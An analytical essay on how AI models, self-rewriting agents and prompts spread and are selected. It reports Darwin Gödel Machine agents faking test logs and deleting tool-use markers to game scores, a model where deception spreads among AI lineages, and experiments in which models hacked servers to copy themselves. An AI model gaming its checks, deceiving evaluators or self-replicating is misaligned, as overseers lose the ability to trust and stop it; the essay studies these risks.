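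Willis and colleagues warn that their method finds the states a population tends towards, not how long it takes to reach them. Under the copying rule, an option with a steady lead of 0.1 would need about 92 rounds to grow from 1% of users to half. That is three months if people reconsider their assistants daily and 21 months if they do so weekly. Each simulation ran for 2,000 rounds, or five and a half years of daily reconsideration. Developers currently replace their flagships about every ten weeks, so the three models would be replaced long before the end. The selfish instruction might survive, because users can give it to the next model.

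The simulation also leaves out switching costs and brand loyalty, which probably make real users slower to switch. In coding apps, Claude leads a cheaper rival that has a higher test score, which suggests that customers do not choose on price and test results alone.

### Quick to adopt, slow to remove

Building a model into a product adds another delay, because other software and staff come to rely on it. In November, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists low cost, easy customization and good performance as the reasons for adopting them.

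Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The committees' report, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), found that an assistant built on Qwen handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that a fine-tuned version summarized about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had used 25 Chinese model families for purposes that each cost at least $5,000.

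The chairmen compare this with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment. Smalley reports a warning that removing the AI models could likewise take years. But the chairmen write in their own foreword that replacing models derived from Chinese ones would take "months of work". DoorDash similarly told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, while most other uses could switch almost immediately.

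DoorDash had a reason to make the task sound manageable, and the chairmen had a reason to make it sound hard, but the company's distinction is still useful. How long it takes to remove a model depends less on the model than on how much a company has built around it, and the same company can have some uses that are quick to remove and others that are slow. In six months, a developer can release two or three new flagship models. Removing an American model with a serious flaw would take just as long.

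People can't replace a model unless they know where it is used. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and according to *Bot Mutiny* the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the original. The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other parts inside a product. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, counts over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face alone, and describes a loop in which wide use leads to more adaptation and then to more use. If Qwen had a harmful behavior that survived fine-tuning, the makers of those derivatives would each have to find it and retrain or replace their own model.

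### Hosted models and downloaded weights

The provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it for everyone, and customers who want to keep the old version have to protest. A downloaded model works without any contact with its developer. The developer can take down the file, tighten the licence or refuse to publish the next version, but existing copies continue to run until their owners get rid of them, and owners can rename them and pass them on.

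Many customers run open-weight models on other companies' computers. Airbnb, for example, runs its customized Qwen models through US service providers, which could refuse to run a dangerous model much as OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o. A few large hosts acting together could therefore end most use of a model within days, even though nobody could recall the weights. A customer with a copy of the weights could still move them to another host or run the model on its own machines.

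A firm that downloads a model and runs its own copy avoids having an update change the model's behaviour overnight, the way one did for ChatGPT's users in April 2025. It can test a new version for as long as it likes and keep the old one if the new one is worse.

The same independence protects people who want a harmful version. The committees' report describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. According to Bot Mutiny, the model originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, and testers cut that to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Zhipu could make the safeguards in its next release harder to remove, but anyone who had already removed them from the current release could keep using it.

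## Agents that rewrite themselves under a developer's rules

When customers replace a model, a person makes the decision, but some research systems leave it to a program. The program follows rules that people wrote in advance, and it copies, alters and tests agents for days without further human input.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. Practical AI systems cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

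Each of their agents is a language model with a Python program around it. The model stays frozen and only the program evolves. The first agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In the main experiment, each round goes as follows:

1. A program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's model o1 reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
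3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the most promising agents get another 140.
5. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

A low score therefore doesn't eliminate an agent, but it does make the agent a less likely parent. The chance that the program picks an agent is proportional to

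1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working offspring it already has. If neither has offspring, the program is about ten times as likely to pick an agent that solves 50% of tasks as one that solves 20%. After nine working offspring, that advantage has almost disappeared. This stops one early success from taking over the archive, and it also slows the spread of any flaw that came with the success.

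After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. The best open-source agent designed by people solved 51% of the same tasks. The evolved agent had gained more precise tools for viewing and editing files and a check that made it try again if it had changed only the tests.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the loop on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, and then tried the best agents with other models and on other tests.

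| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The evolved code still helped after the researchers swapped the model underneath it. Useful tools can therefore carry over to a new model, but replacing the model may not remove unwanted behavior that has evolved in the code.

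Selection can also exaggerate progress. The winner solved 38% of the 50 Polyglot tasks that the loop used to compare agents, but 30.7% of the whole benchmark. With only 50 tasks, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so luck could explain the difference.

In one comparison run, the first agent did all the rewriting, and the gains soon tapered off. In another, the program kept only the newest working agent, so one bad rewrite held back all later agents. The archive avoids this problem. In the main run, the best agent descended from two agents that had each scored lower than their own parents.

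### How long a generation takes

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. It produced 80 agents, an average of one every 4.2 hours. Two rounds ran at once, so each took about 8.4 hours. That is the shortest possible generation, since an agent can become a parent as soon as it has a score.

But agents stay in the archive, and some have offspring much later. If every agent were equally likely to be the next parent, the newest agents after 80 rounds would be only about five generations from the first, which works out to almost three days per generation. The actual rule favours strong agents with few offspring, which are often recent, so the generation time is probably between 8.4 hours and three days.

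Even three days is short compared with the roughly ten weeks between flagship models. In ten weeks, the same set-up could produce 400 agents.

Most of the money probably went on testing, since trying one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. On Polyglot, with a cheaper model, 60 tasks cost about $5. Testing copies takes time and money, which limits this kind of selection far more than the effort of making them.

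### Agents that gamed the score

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that software tests had passed, although it had never run them. The agent's model later read the log and treated it as evidence that the code worked.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the goal to stopping agents from making up tool calls, and ran the loop for 150 rounds. Their program added markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. Each agent tried three tasks and could score up to 2.

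One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, partly because its ancestors had learned to delete invented tool calls from their output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two rewrites by removing the markers, which its instructions had told it not to change. The researchers had also hidden the checking code from the agents, because they cheated more often when they could see it.

The cheating agent would have ranked first by score alone, but the researchers caught it because the archive records every change. In the coding runs, agents with perfect scores can't be chosen as parents, so a cheating agent that scored 100% would have had no offspring. One that scored 90% would have been about twice as likely to be chosen as an agent that scored 50% without cheating.

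Cheating was also possible in the coding runs. When o1 diagnosed a failure, it could see the benchmark's private tests for that task, so it could have passed on the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. Gains on other benchmarks also make it unlikely that memorised answers explain much of the improvement.

### Later self-rewriting systems

An agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes a system that therefore rates an agent by its descendants' results. The system beat earlier self-improving coding agents in less running time.

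In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Other systems let agents change more of the process. AIDE², which Lo and Zhao cite as a recent example, is an AI research agent that repeatedly modifies its own code and evaluates the results. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

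*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. This may take less time than any generation, but it is a change within one agent. It becomes selection only if somebody keeps the altered tools and copies them more often than other tools.

### Agents that earn, breed and go bankrupt

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a population of agents that reproduce and die during a single run. All the agents use the same frozen model. Each has a prompt that determines when it may act, another that determines what it does, a fixed bid, and a sum of money.

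At each step of a task, the eligible agent with the highest bid acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward for the step. Suppose a planner bids 2 and acts first, then an executor bids 3 and finishes the task for a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 3 from the executor, a profit of 1. The executor pays 3 and receives 10, a profit of 7.

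Every agent also pays rent between tasks. At a rent of 2, the planner would lose 1 per task. If it had started with 10, it would go bankrupt after the eleventh task, even if the executor could not have succeeded without it. The program deletes bankrupt agents and replaces them with altered copies of rich agents and corrected versions of failed ones.

This resembles the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, except that agents here also earn money from one another. People set the reward for the finished task, but trades between the agents determine which of them get credit and therefore reproduce.

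Agent births and deaths clearly affected the results. On questions about company finances, the full system averaged 52.5%, against 45% for a single agent with access to every tool. The average fell to 26% without corrected versions of failed agents, and to 33.5% without copies of rich ones. In a chip-design task, one planning agent produced two offspring. In another, both offspring of an agent that summarised earlier attempts went bankrupt.

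In mathematics, Qi and colleagues report a rise from 15.9% to 57% in their best run, above the 51.9% of a single unrestricted agent. The average across runs was 43.9%, below the single agent's score.

A market like this could also support freeloaders. A new agent always bids slightly more than its rivals in the first auction it can enter, so that it gets at least one chance to act. Its bid goes to whichever agent acted just before it. An agent that often acted just before newcomers could survive on their bids for a while without doing useful work.

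Qi and colleagues stop all births, deaths and payments before they test the final population. This is a useful precaution for any product built this way, because customers then get the same agents that people tested.

### When AIs design their successors

Harris models a more advanced loop in which AI programs design their own successors and people decide how much computing power those successors get. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power its successors get.

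Fitness can fall even when people give more resources to better programs, because a successful AI may design poor successors. The transmission term of the Price equation can then outweigh the selection term. If programs were copied exactly, fitness would never fall.

Two programs might start with ten copies each. People fund four successors for each copy of program A, but these turn out badly, and from then on each copy gets only one. Each copy of program B gets two successors, and so does each of its descendants.

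| Generation | A's line | B's line | Average fitness | Average fitness with locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

Without locking, A's line makes up two-thirds of the population after one generation and a fifth after four. Average fitness approaches 2, below its starting value of 3. The long-run outcome depends on the growth rate of each program's whole line of descendants, which Harris calls its lineage exponent. This exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B.

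The last column assumes that 10% of A's first successors are "locked" copies, which have A's fitness and produce only exact copies of themselves. They start as 4 programs out of 60, but they quadruple every generation and are a majority by the fourth. Average fitness then approaches 4.

Harris proves that if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any program in the tree can reach. Without an upper limit on fitness, low-fitness programs can keep reappearing in large numbers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive serves a similar purpose to locking because it keeps good agents available after a bad rewrite.

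Locking preserves whatever traits earned a program its computing power, including deception. Suppose real ability can add at most 10 points to a program's fitness and deceiving human evaluators can add at most 2. A program can reach the maximum of 12 only by being as able and as deceptive as possible. Deception therefore spreads even though it adds much less to fitness than ability does.

This result assumes that the two contributions add up and that a program's deceptiveness does not affect how well it designs successors. If evaluators often caught deceptive programs and cut off their computing power, deception would lower fitness and the result would no longer apply. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and the merging of code from different lineages.

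Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people but not, as Harris acknowledges, for gaming the test. The agent that removed the markers was scored automatically, not by a human evaluator. Objective tests are still worth having, partly because researchers can rerun them and inspect how an agent passed.

A population with high average fitness may still be unsafe if one badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe, even when nearly all the others are useful.

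### Selection, learning and search compared

In Lo and Zhao's model, individuals choose between two actions, and a population grows fastest when it mixes them in the right proportion. The environment then changes, and the best share for the first action moves from 40% to 60%. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting:

- Selection alone: behaviours stay fixed, and individuals that already choose the first action 60% of the time gradually outnumber the rest.
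- Inherited learning: the others also close a fixed part of their remaining gap in each generation and pass on the improvement.
- Self-directed search: they first create several variants of themselves, keep the best, and then learn as before.

In the numerical example, one individual in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour, learning closes 10% of the gap per generation, and a single variant can close up to half of it. The table gives the average time the population takes to recover 99% of the growth it was losing through its outdated behaviour.

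| Way of adapting | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Inherited learning | 22 |
| Search with one variant | 6.2 |
| Search with ten variants | 3.9 |

Selection alone is slow mainly because the right behaviour is very rare at first. Learning doesn't require a rare type to multiply first.

The ranking depends on how well the individuals learn. Learning is faster than selection alone only if it closes more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, where Δ is the growth advantage of those that already behave correctly. Here the threshold is 7.8%, so a learning rate of 10% only just exceeds it. At 1%, learning takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone. Search speeds up learning even below the threshold. The ranking of average times also holds only for strict enough targets, such as eliminating nearly all of the loss.

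The model probably overstates how well search works, because it assumes that every variant moves in the intended direction, while many real code changes make an agent worse. The figures also count generations, not hours. If an agent tests ten variants one after another, a generation may take several times as long as with one, which would outweigh the reduction from 6.2 generations to 3.9. If it tests them in parallel, the extra variants cost money but add little time.

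### Searching harder for the wrong thing

A small example shows how much sooner extra search reaches the wrong behaviour in Lo and Zhao's model when the evaluation has the wrong target. Suppose a customer-service agent approves 40% of refund claims when it should approve 60%. The program that rewrites it relies on customer ratings, which are highest when it approves 90%. With the same settings as before, each round multiplies the average distance from 90% by

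0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × n / (n + 1))

where n is the number of variants. The 0.9 comes from learning, and the rest from keeping the variant that moved furthest. The factor is 0.675 for one variant and about 0.49 for ten.

| Round | Claims approved, one variant per round | Claims approved, ten variants per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 56% | 65% |
| 2 | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 75% | 84% |
| 4 | 80% | 87% |
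| 5 | 83% | 89% |

The first round improves the agent in both cases, which might persuade the company to trust the ratings. With ten variants, the agent is further from 60% after three rounds than it was at the start. With one variant, this takes five rounds. Slower search would give the company two more rounds to notice the problem, but it would not fix the ratings.

The larger the mistake, the faster selection by real results corrects it. Suppose one agent in 10,000 still approves the correct 60% of claims after the others have settled at the wrong target of 90%, and agents multiply according to how well their decisions turn out. The correct type needs about 30 generations to become the majority. If the wrong target had been 65%, it would need about 1,700, because the smaller error does less harm and gives the correct type only a small advantage.

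The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such correction, because only the benchmark influences which agents have offspring. A company could add one by leaving some agents' behaviour unchanged and comparing their real results with those of the rewritten agents.

### What people still control

People choose the benchmark, which determines the direction of selection, and set the budget, which limits how many variants the loop can test. In Lo and Zhao's model, every extra variant makes adaptation at least slightly faster, so if speed is the only goal, this limit has to come from outside.

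Researchers can also switch the loop off. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and restricted internet access, so stopping the program would have stopped all further copying. The researchers still warn users of their published code that programs written by the model may behave destructively.

These controls depend on agents being unable to alter some parts of the system. That protection can easily fail. In the marker experiment, the agents could not see the checking code but could still remove the evidence it relied on. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a component that agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. This is more important in systems like Hyperagents, because their agents can change more of the process.

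### What passes unseen between reviews

At the pace of the SWE-bench run, a weekly review would cover 40 new agents, and one engineer could read every change. But at Polyglot's prices, the same $22,000 would test 4,400 agents. Reading all their changes at ten minutes per agent would take 733 hours, or more than four months of full-time work.

With that many agents, luck alone can look like progress. If all 4,400 had a 30% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the best scorer would probably solve about half the tasks. A reviewer who saw only that score would think the loop had worked very well. Retesting the winner on new tasks would reveal the mistake.

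Checking agents at random is a poor way to find rare cheats. If four of the 4,400 cheat, a random sample of 100 has only a 9% chance of including one. Reading the code of the ten highest scorers is usually better, because successful cheating raises an agent's rank.

That doesn't work for a harmful trait with no effect on the score. Suppose a rewrite gives an early agent a much better editing tool but also makes it stop asking for permission before deleting files. Its descendants will inherit both changes. By the next review, nearly all the best agents may delete files without asking, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the problem. The reviewer would have to compare them with the first agent.

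A record of descent makes this much easier. If every agent were equally likely to be a parent, the newest of 4,400 agents would on average be only about nine rewrites from the first. Strong selection would make the line longer, but a reviewer could still read every change in the winner's ancestry and skip the thousands of others. In the marker experiment, the reviewer would have had to read two changes. Reviewing changes this way would be much harder with the AIs Harris has in mind, whose successors may have little in common with them after one generation.

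## Copies and instructions that spread without a developer's permission

The researchers who ran the Darwin Gödel Machine could end all its copying by stopping one program on their own computers. Stopping a replicator, an AI system that makes working copies of itself without a person starting each one, would be much harder if its copies ran on machines belonging to thousands of strangers. A prompt or a file of instructions can spread in a similar way. It is far smaller than a model, and it can change the behaviour of any model that reads it.

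### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported an early test of whether AI models could copy themselves. An open-weight model from Meta's Llama family made a running copy of itself on a separate filesystem in 50% of attempts, and one from Alibaba's Qwen family did so in 90%, according to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary that also found statistical gaps in the work. In a later Fudan test, a smaller Qwen model succeeded in 70% of attempts. It had direct access to the target machine, so the test did not show whether it could have gained access on its own.

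In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues broke self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, installing them on a new machine and staying there for a long time. Their benchmark, RepliBench, had 86 tasks in 20 families. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the families when it had ten tries at each task. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat. They scored the parts separately, and a model that can do each part may still fail to do all four in a row. If four independent steps each succeed 80% of the time, all four succeed 41% of the time.

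In May, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could break into a weakly protected server, install a model there and get it to answer questions (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model doing the copying | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Runs the model refused |
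|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 (0%) | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 (0%) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 56% |

Refusals greatly affect some of these rates. Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in only 7% of all its runs. But refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model, because anyone can fine-tune them away.

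In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on one machine. It copied itself to a second machine, that copy copied itself to a third, and the third copied itself to a fourth. The machines were on three continents, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy.

The targets were easy because each server had one deliberate weakness and none of the defences of a real network, and the prompt named the server to attack. The server also needed a graphics processor big enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory, but they did not test whether a model could do it.

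They also distinguish ability from inclination. Their experiment tested only ability, because the models had instructions to spread. They note that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although models' measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using self-replicating agents than about AI acting alone.

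### The Android TV experiments

Few internet-connected machines have a large graphics processor, but many are cheap household devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) reports tests at Anthropic of whether a replicator could use those devices instead. A 9-billion-parameter model got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, where it produced only 0.39 tokens a second.

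They then built a closed network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from Zhipu, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the research. Smaller models could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that models of up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

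Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, replied that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread and that the target machines required no login (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). Zhou and Freeman had described their result as an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

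Kurtzer is right that the network experiment did not show self-replication. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it, and it installed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on them instead. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. Air and colleagues had already shown a model copying itself in full, but only onto expensive hardware. Nobody has yet shown a model copying itself onto cheap devices, with copies that can keep spreading by themselves.

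### How fast copies could multiply

Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy makes one attempt an hour and a third of the attempts succeed, as they did for Qwen3.6-27B, the population grows by a third every hour and doubles in about 2.4 hours. At a success rate of 6%, Qwen3.5-122B's rate at the third step of a laboratory chain, it doubles in about 12 hours. Both figures assume that the copies never run out of vulnerable servers with suitable processors.

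Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to take days to double in number. This is plausible because the TV boxes generate 0.39 tokens a second, so an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to copy itself would need about three days.

Criminals have already hijacked such devices in large numbers without AI. The Kimwolf network included more than 2 million hijacked devices at its peak, many of them Android TV boxes, according to 华尔街见闻. With 15 boxes per copy, 2 million devices would hold about 133,000 copies of the model. Reaching that number from one copy would take 17 doublings, or about seven weeks at three days per doubling. Growth would probably slow before then, as the devices that were easiest to hijack ran out and owners unplugged or repaired some of those already hijacked.

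### Why a growing population need not evolve

None of these tests measured selection. A population can grow from one copy to 133,000 without any trait becoming more common, because copies of the same weights do not differ. In the chain across three continents, each copy also passed on the original prompt unchanged, so the fourth machine ran the same model with the same prompt as the first.

The copies differed in small ways, such as the scripts that started the model and the format of its settings. But if every agent writes a new script for the machine it is setting up, a script that works unusually well is not passed on to later copies.

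Fine-tuning could produce larger differences. Someone could retrain one copy to be faster or more persistent, and its descendants would inherit the change if it copied its own weights. But in a minority of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying its own weights. If a fine-tuned agent did this, its descendants would lack the change.

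Notes are a more likely source of inherited differences because agents can write them while they work. In another of Zhou and Freeman's experiments, agents tried to set up a model on unfamiliar hardware, and each new agent inherited the notes of earlier ones. The success rate was 45% in the first of six generations and between 61% and 84% in the later ones, although nobody retrained the agents' own model. 华尔街见闻 compares this to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

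The comparison is good, but it describes inherited learning rather than selection, because the researchers passed notes down a line without choosing between rival sets. In the Price equation, such a change belongs to the transmission term. Selection would need several sets of notes in circulation, some of which led to more copies than others.

Selection would also need time, and a fast-growing population may not provide enough. Suppose 100 copies are spreading, and each makes one attempt at a new copy per round. Ninety-nine have notes that give a 61% success rate, and one has notes that give 84%. Copies with the better notes multiply 1.84-fold per round and the others 1.61-fold, an advantage of s = 0.14. After 15 rounds there are about 135,000 copies, enough to fill 2 million TV boxes, but only 7% of them have the better notes. It would take 35 rounds for copies with the better notes to become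 the majority. Most of the selection would therefore happen after the initial spread, while copies were replacing others that people had removed. The exception would be a variant that could use a new kind of device, because it could keep growing after its rivals had filled the devices available to them.

People could also supply the variation. A criminal group might release several versions, see which spread furthest and build the next version from that one. This would be a breeder scenario, although the victims would not choose what got copied.

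No one has yet published a case of an inherited difference making copies of a model spread faster outside a laboratory. In the nearest real events, agents shared text, not weights. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated for days on an unauthorised message board during their hack of Hugging Face. Agents could pass useful notes to one another on such a board without having to multiply.

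### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Thomas Ray started around 1990, shows what can happen when copies vary and nobody chooses between them. Its first program had 80 instructions and did nothing but copy itself. The system flipped random bits, so some copies had errors, and it deleted old programs when memory filled up. Shorter programs took less time to copy and soon became common. Some were parasites of 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved ways to take processing time from the parasites. The shortest program that could still copy itself without help had 22 instructions.

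This took hundreds of generations. A typical world had room for about 750 of the original programs, and each needed roughly 800 steps to make a copy. A run of 500 million steps therefore lasted about 800 generations, and more as the programs got shorter. Eight hundred generations would take a month at 54 minutes each, and more than six years at three days each.

AI models would probably evolve less readily than Ray's programs. Ordinary file transfers detect and correct errors, so copying a model does not introduce mutations the way Tierra did. A random change to an 80-instruction program can also remove a whole function, whereas a random change to one of a model's several billion weights will usually have no noticeable effect. As in Tierra, though, smaller models might outcompete larger ones, even if they were less capable, because they would take less time to transfer and could run on more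 devices.

### Personas that users carried between chatbots

From about April 2025, some people who had long conversations with ChatGPT, especially with GPT-4o, found it speaking as a conscious being with its own name and mission. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts on Reddit and other sites, and called these characters "Spiral Personas" because so many of them talked about spirals. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes people posting on behalf of AIs that claimed to be sentient and promoted quasi-religious ideas about "The Spiral" and recursion.

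Some of the posts helped produce more personas. "Seeds" were prompts that a reader could paste into a new conversation to bring out a similar character, and "spores" were texts meant to preserve a character so that someone could revive it later. Users therefore shared a text of perhaps a few hundred words, while the model that acted on it stayed on a company's servers.

Variation is the easiest of Lewontin's conditions to establish here, because users and chatbots wrote many different seeds and anyone could edit one before reposting it.

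Inheritance is less certain. If a seed mentions spirals and the new persona talks about them, the trait may have come from the seed or from the model itself. Perez and colleagues found that when the same model repeatedly rewrites its own output, very different starting texts often drift towards the same end state. GPT-4o may have had a similar tendency in long mystical conversations, so two users could get nearly the same persona without having seen the same seed. Researchers could test this by pasting seeds, and unrelated mystical texts of the same length, into new conversations with several models. If both kinds of text produced the same character, the resemblance would be weak evidence of inheritance.

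The evidence for unequal copying is weaker still. Lopez searched for accounts that showed the pattern, so the search found seeds that worked. We can't tell from it how many seeds people tried once and forgot, or whether the successful ones had anything in common.

The generation time is also a guess. Pasting a seed takes seconds, but a new persona produces another seed only after its user has talked to it for a while and decided to post something, and then another reader has to try it. A week to a month per generation seems reasonable, which would put between 5 and about 22 generations in the five months between April and Lopez's post in September. For one seed to go from 1% of those in use to half in that time, people would have to copy it about 24% more often than its rivals if a generation took a week, and two and a half times as often if it took a month. Popular posts on social media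 often get far more than two and a half times as many readers as ordinary ones, so selection could have been fast enough, although luck also produces large differences in readership.

A simpler explanation is that people copied what they liked or thought was right. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that users who believed the personas were sentient may have thought they were giving humanitarian aid to beings in danger. The commenter considered this altruism rather than parasitism, though probably misguided.

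This explanation accounts for most of what Lopez found without assuming that the personas had any aims, but it doesn't rule out selection. If people preferred some seeds and posted them more often, and the new personas inherited what people had liked, then all three conditions held and the users did the selecting. Customers did much the same when they chose flattering chatbots.

The word "parasitic" adds the claim that the personas spread at their users' expense. Lopez thought this was true of most cases, but also that many were fairly harmless and that psychosis was the exception. *Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites would predict, and treats the pattern of text, not the persona, as the thing that replicates. This makes the claim easier to test, because researchers can count copies of a text. They could compare two versions of a seed that readers like equally,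 only one of which produces a persona that asks its user to spread the word. If that version is copied more, the persona's behaviour is helping it to spread. If both are copied equally often, people's tastes are enough to explain the result.

### Instructions shared on Moltbook

A person had to copy a persona's text from one chatbot to the next. Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, removed some of that work. It opened in late January 2026, and its homepage soon listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Many of the agents also worked elsewhere as personal assistants or programmers, so what they picked up on the site could affect that work.

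The agents exchanged tools, strategies and instructions, including skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular task. *When Agents Talk* (2026) warns that malicious instructions could spread through such a network and that large numbers of agents could act on them.

These instructions varied, and some reached far more agents than others. Agents could vote posts up or down, authors earned a reputation score called karma, and the site's rankings and feeds influenced what each agent saw.

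Selection depends on how often agents copy an instruction, which can differ greatly from how many see it. A post that 100,000 agents read without saving anything from it has produced no copies, while a skill file that 50 agents install has produced 50. Vote counts are therefore weak evidence about selection unless popular instructions are also the ones that agents keep.

Research on Moltbook suggests that agents kept rather little of what they encountered there. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites a finding that an agent's behaviour on the site depended mostly on its SOUL.md file, which describes its character, rather than on how other agents responded to it. Changing that file had a large effect. People usually write the file, but an agent with permission can edit its own, and in some documented cases agents that did so changed personality or became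 hostile. This evidence shows that an inherited difference affected behaviour outside a laboratory, but not that the changed files spread to other agents.

How long a generation takes depends on who has to approve the change. An agent that checks the site every six hours and can edit its own files could read an instruction, save it and post it again within a day. If its owner has to install every new skill, a generation may take days or weeks. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) covers the site's first 12 days, in which agents wrote 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments. An instruction with a 10% advantage needs about 48 generations to spread from 1% of agents to half. That would fit into 12 days only if agents adopted and reposted instructions at every six-hour check, and the influence of the SOUL.md file suggests that most of them didn't.

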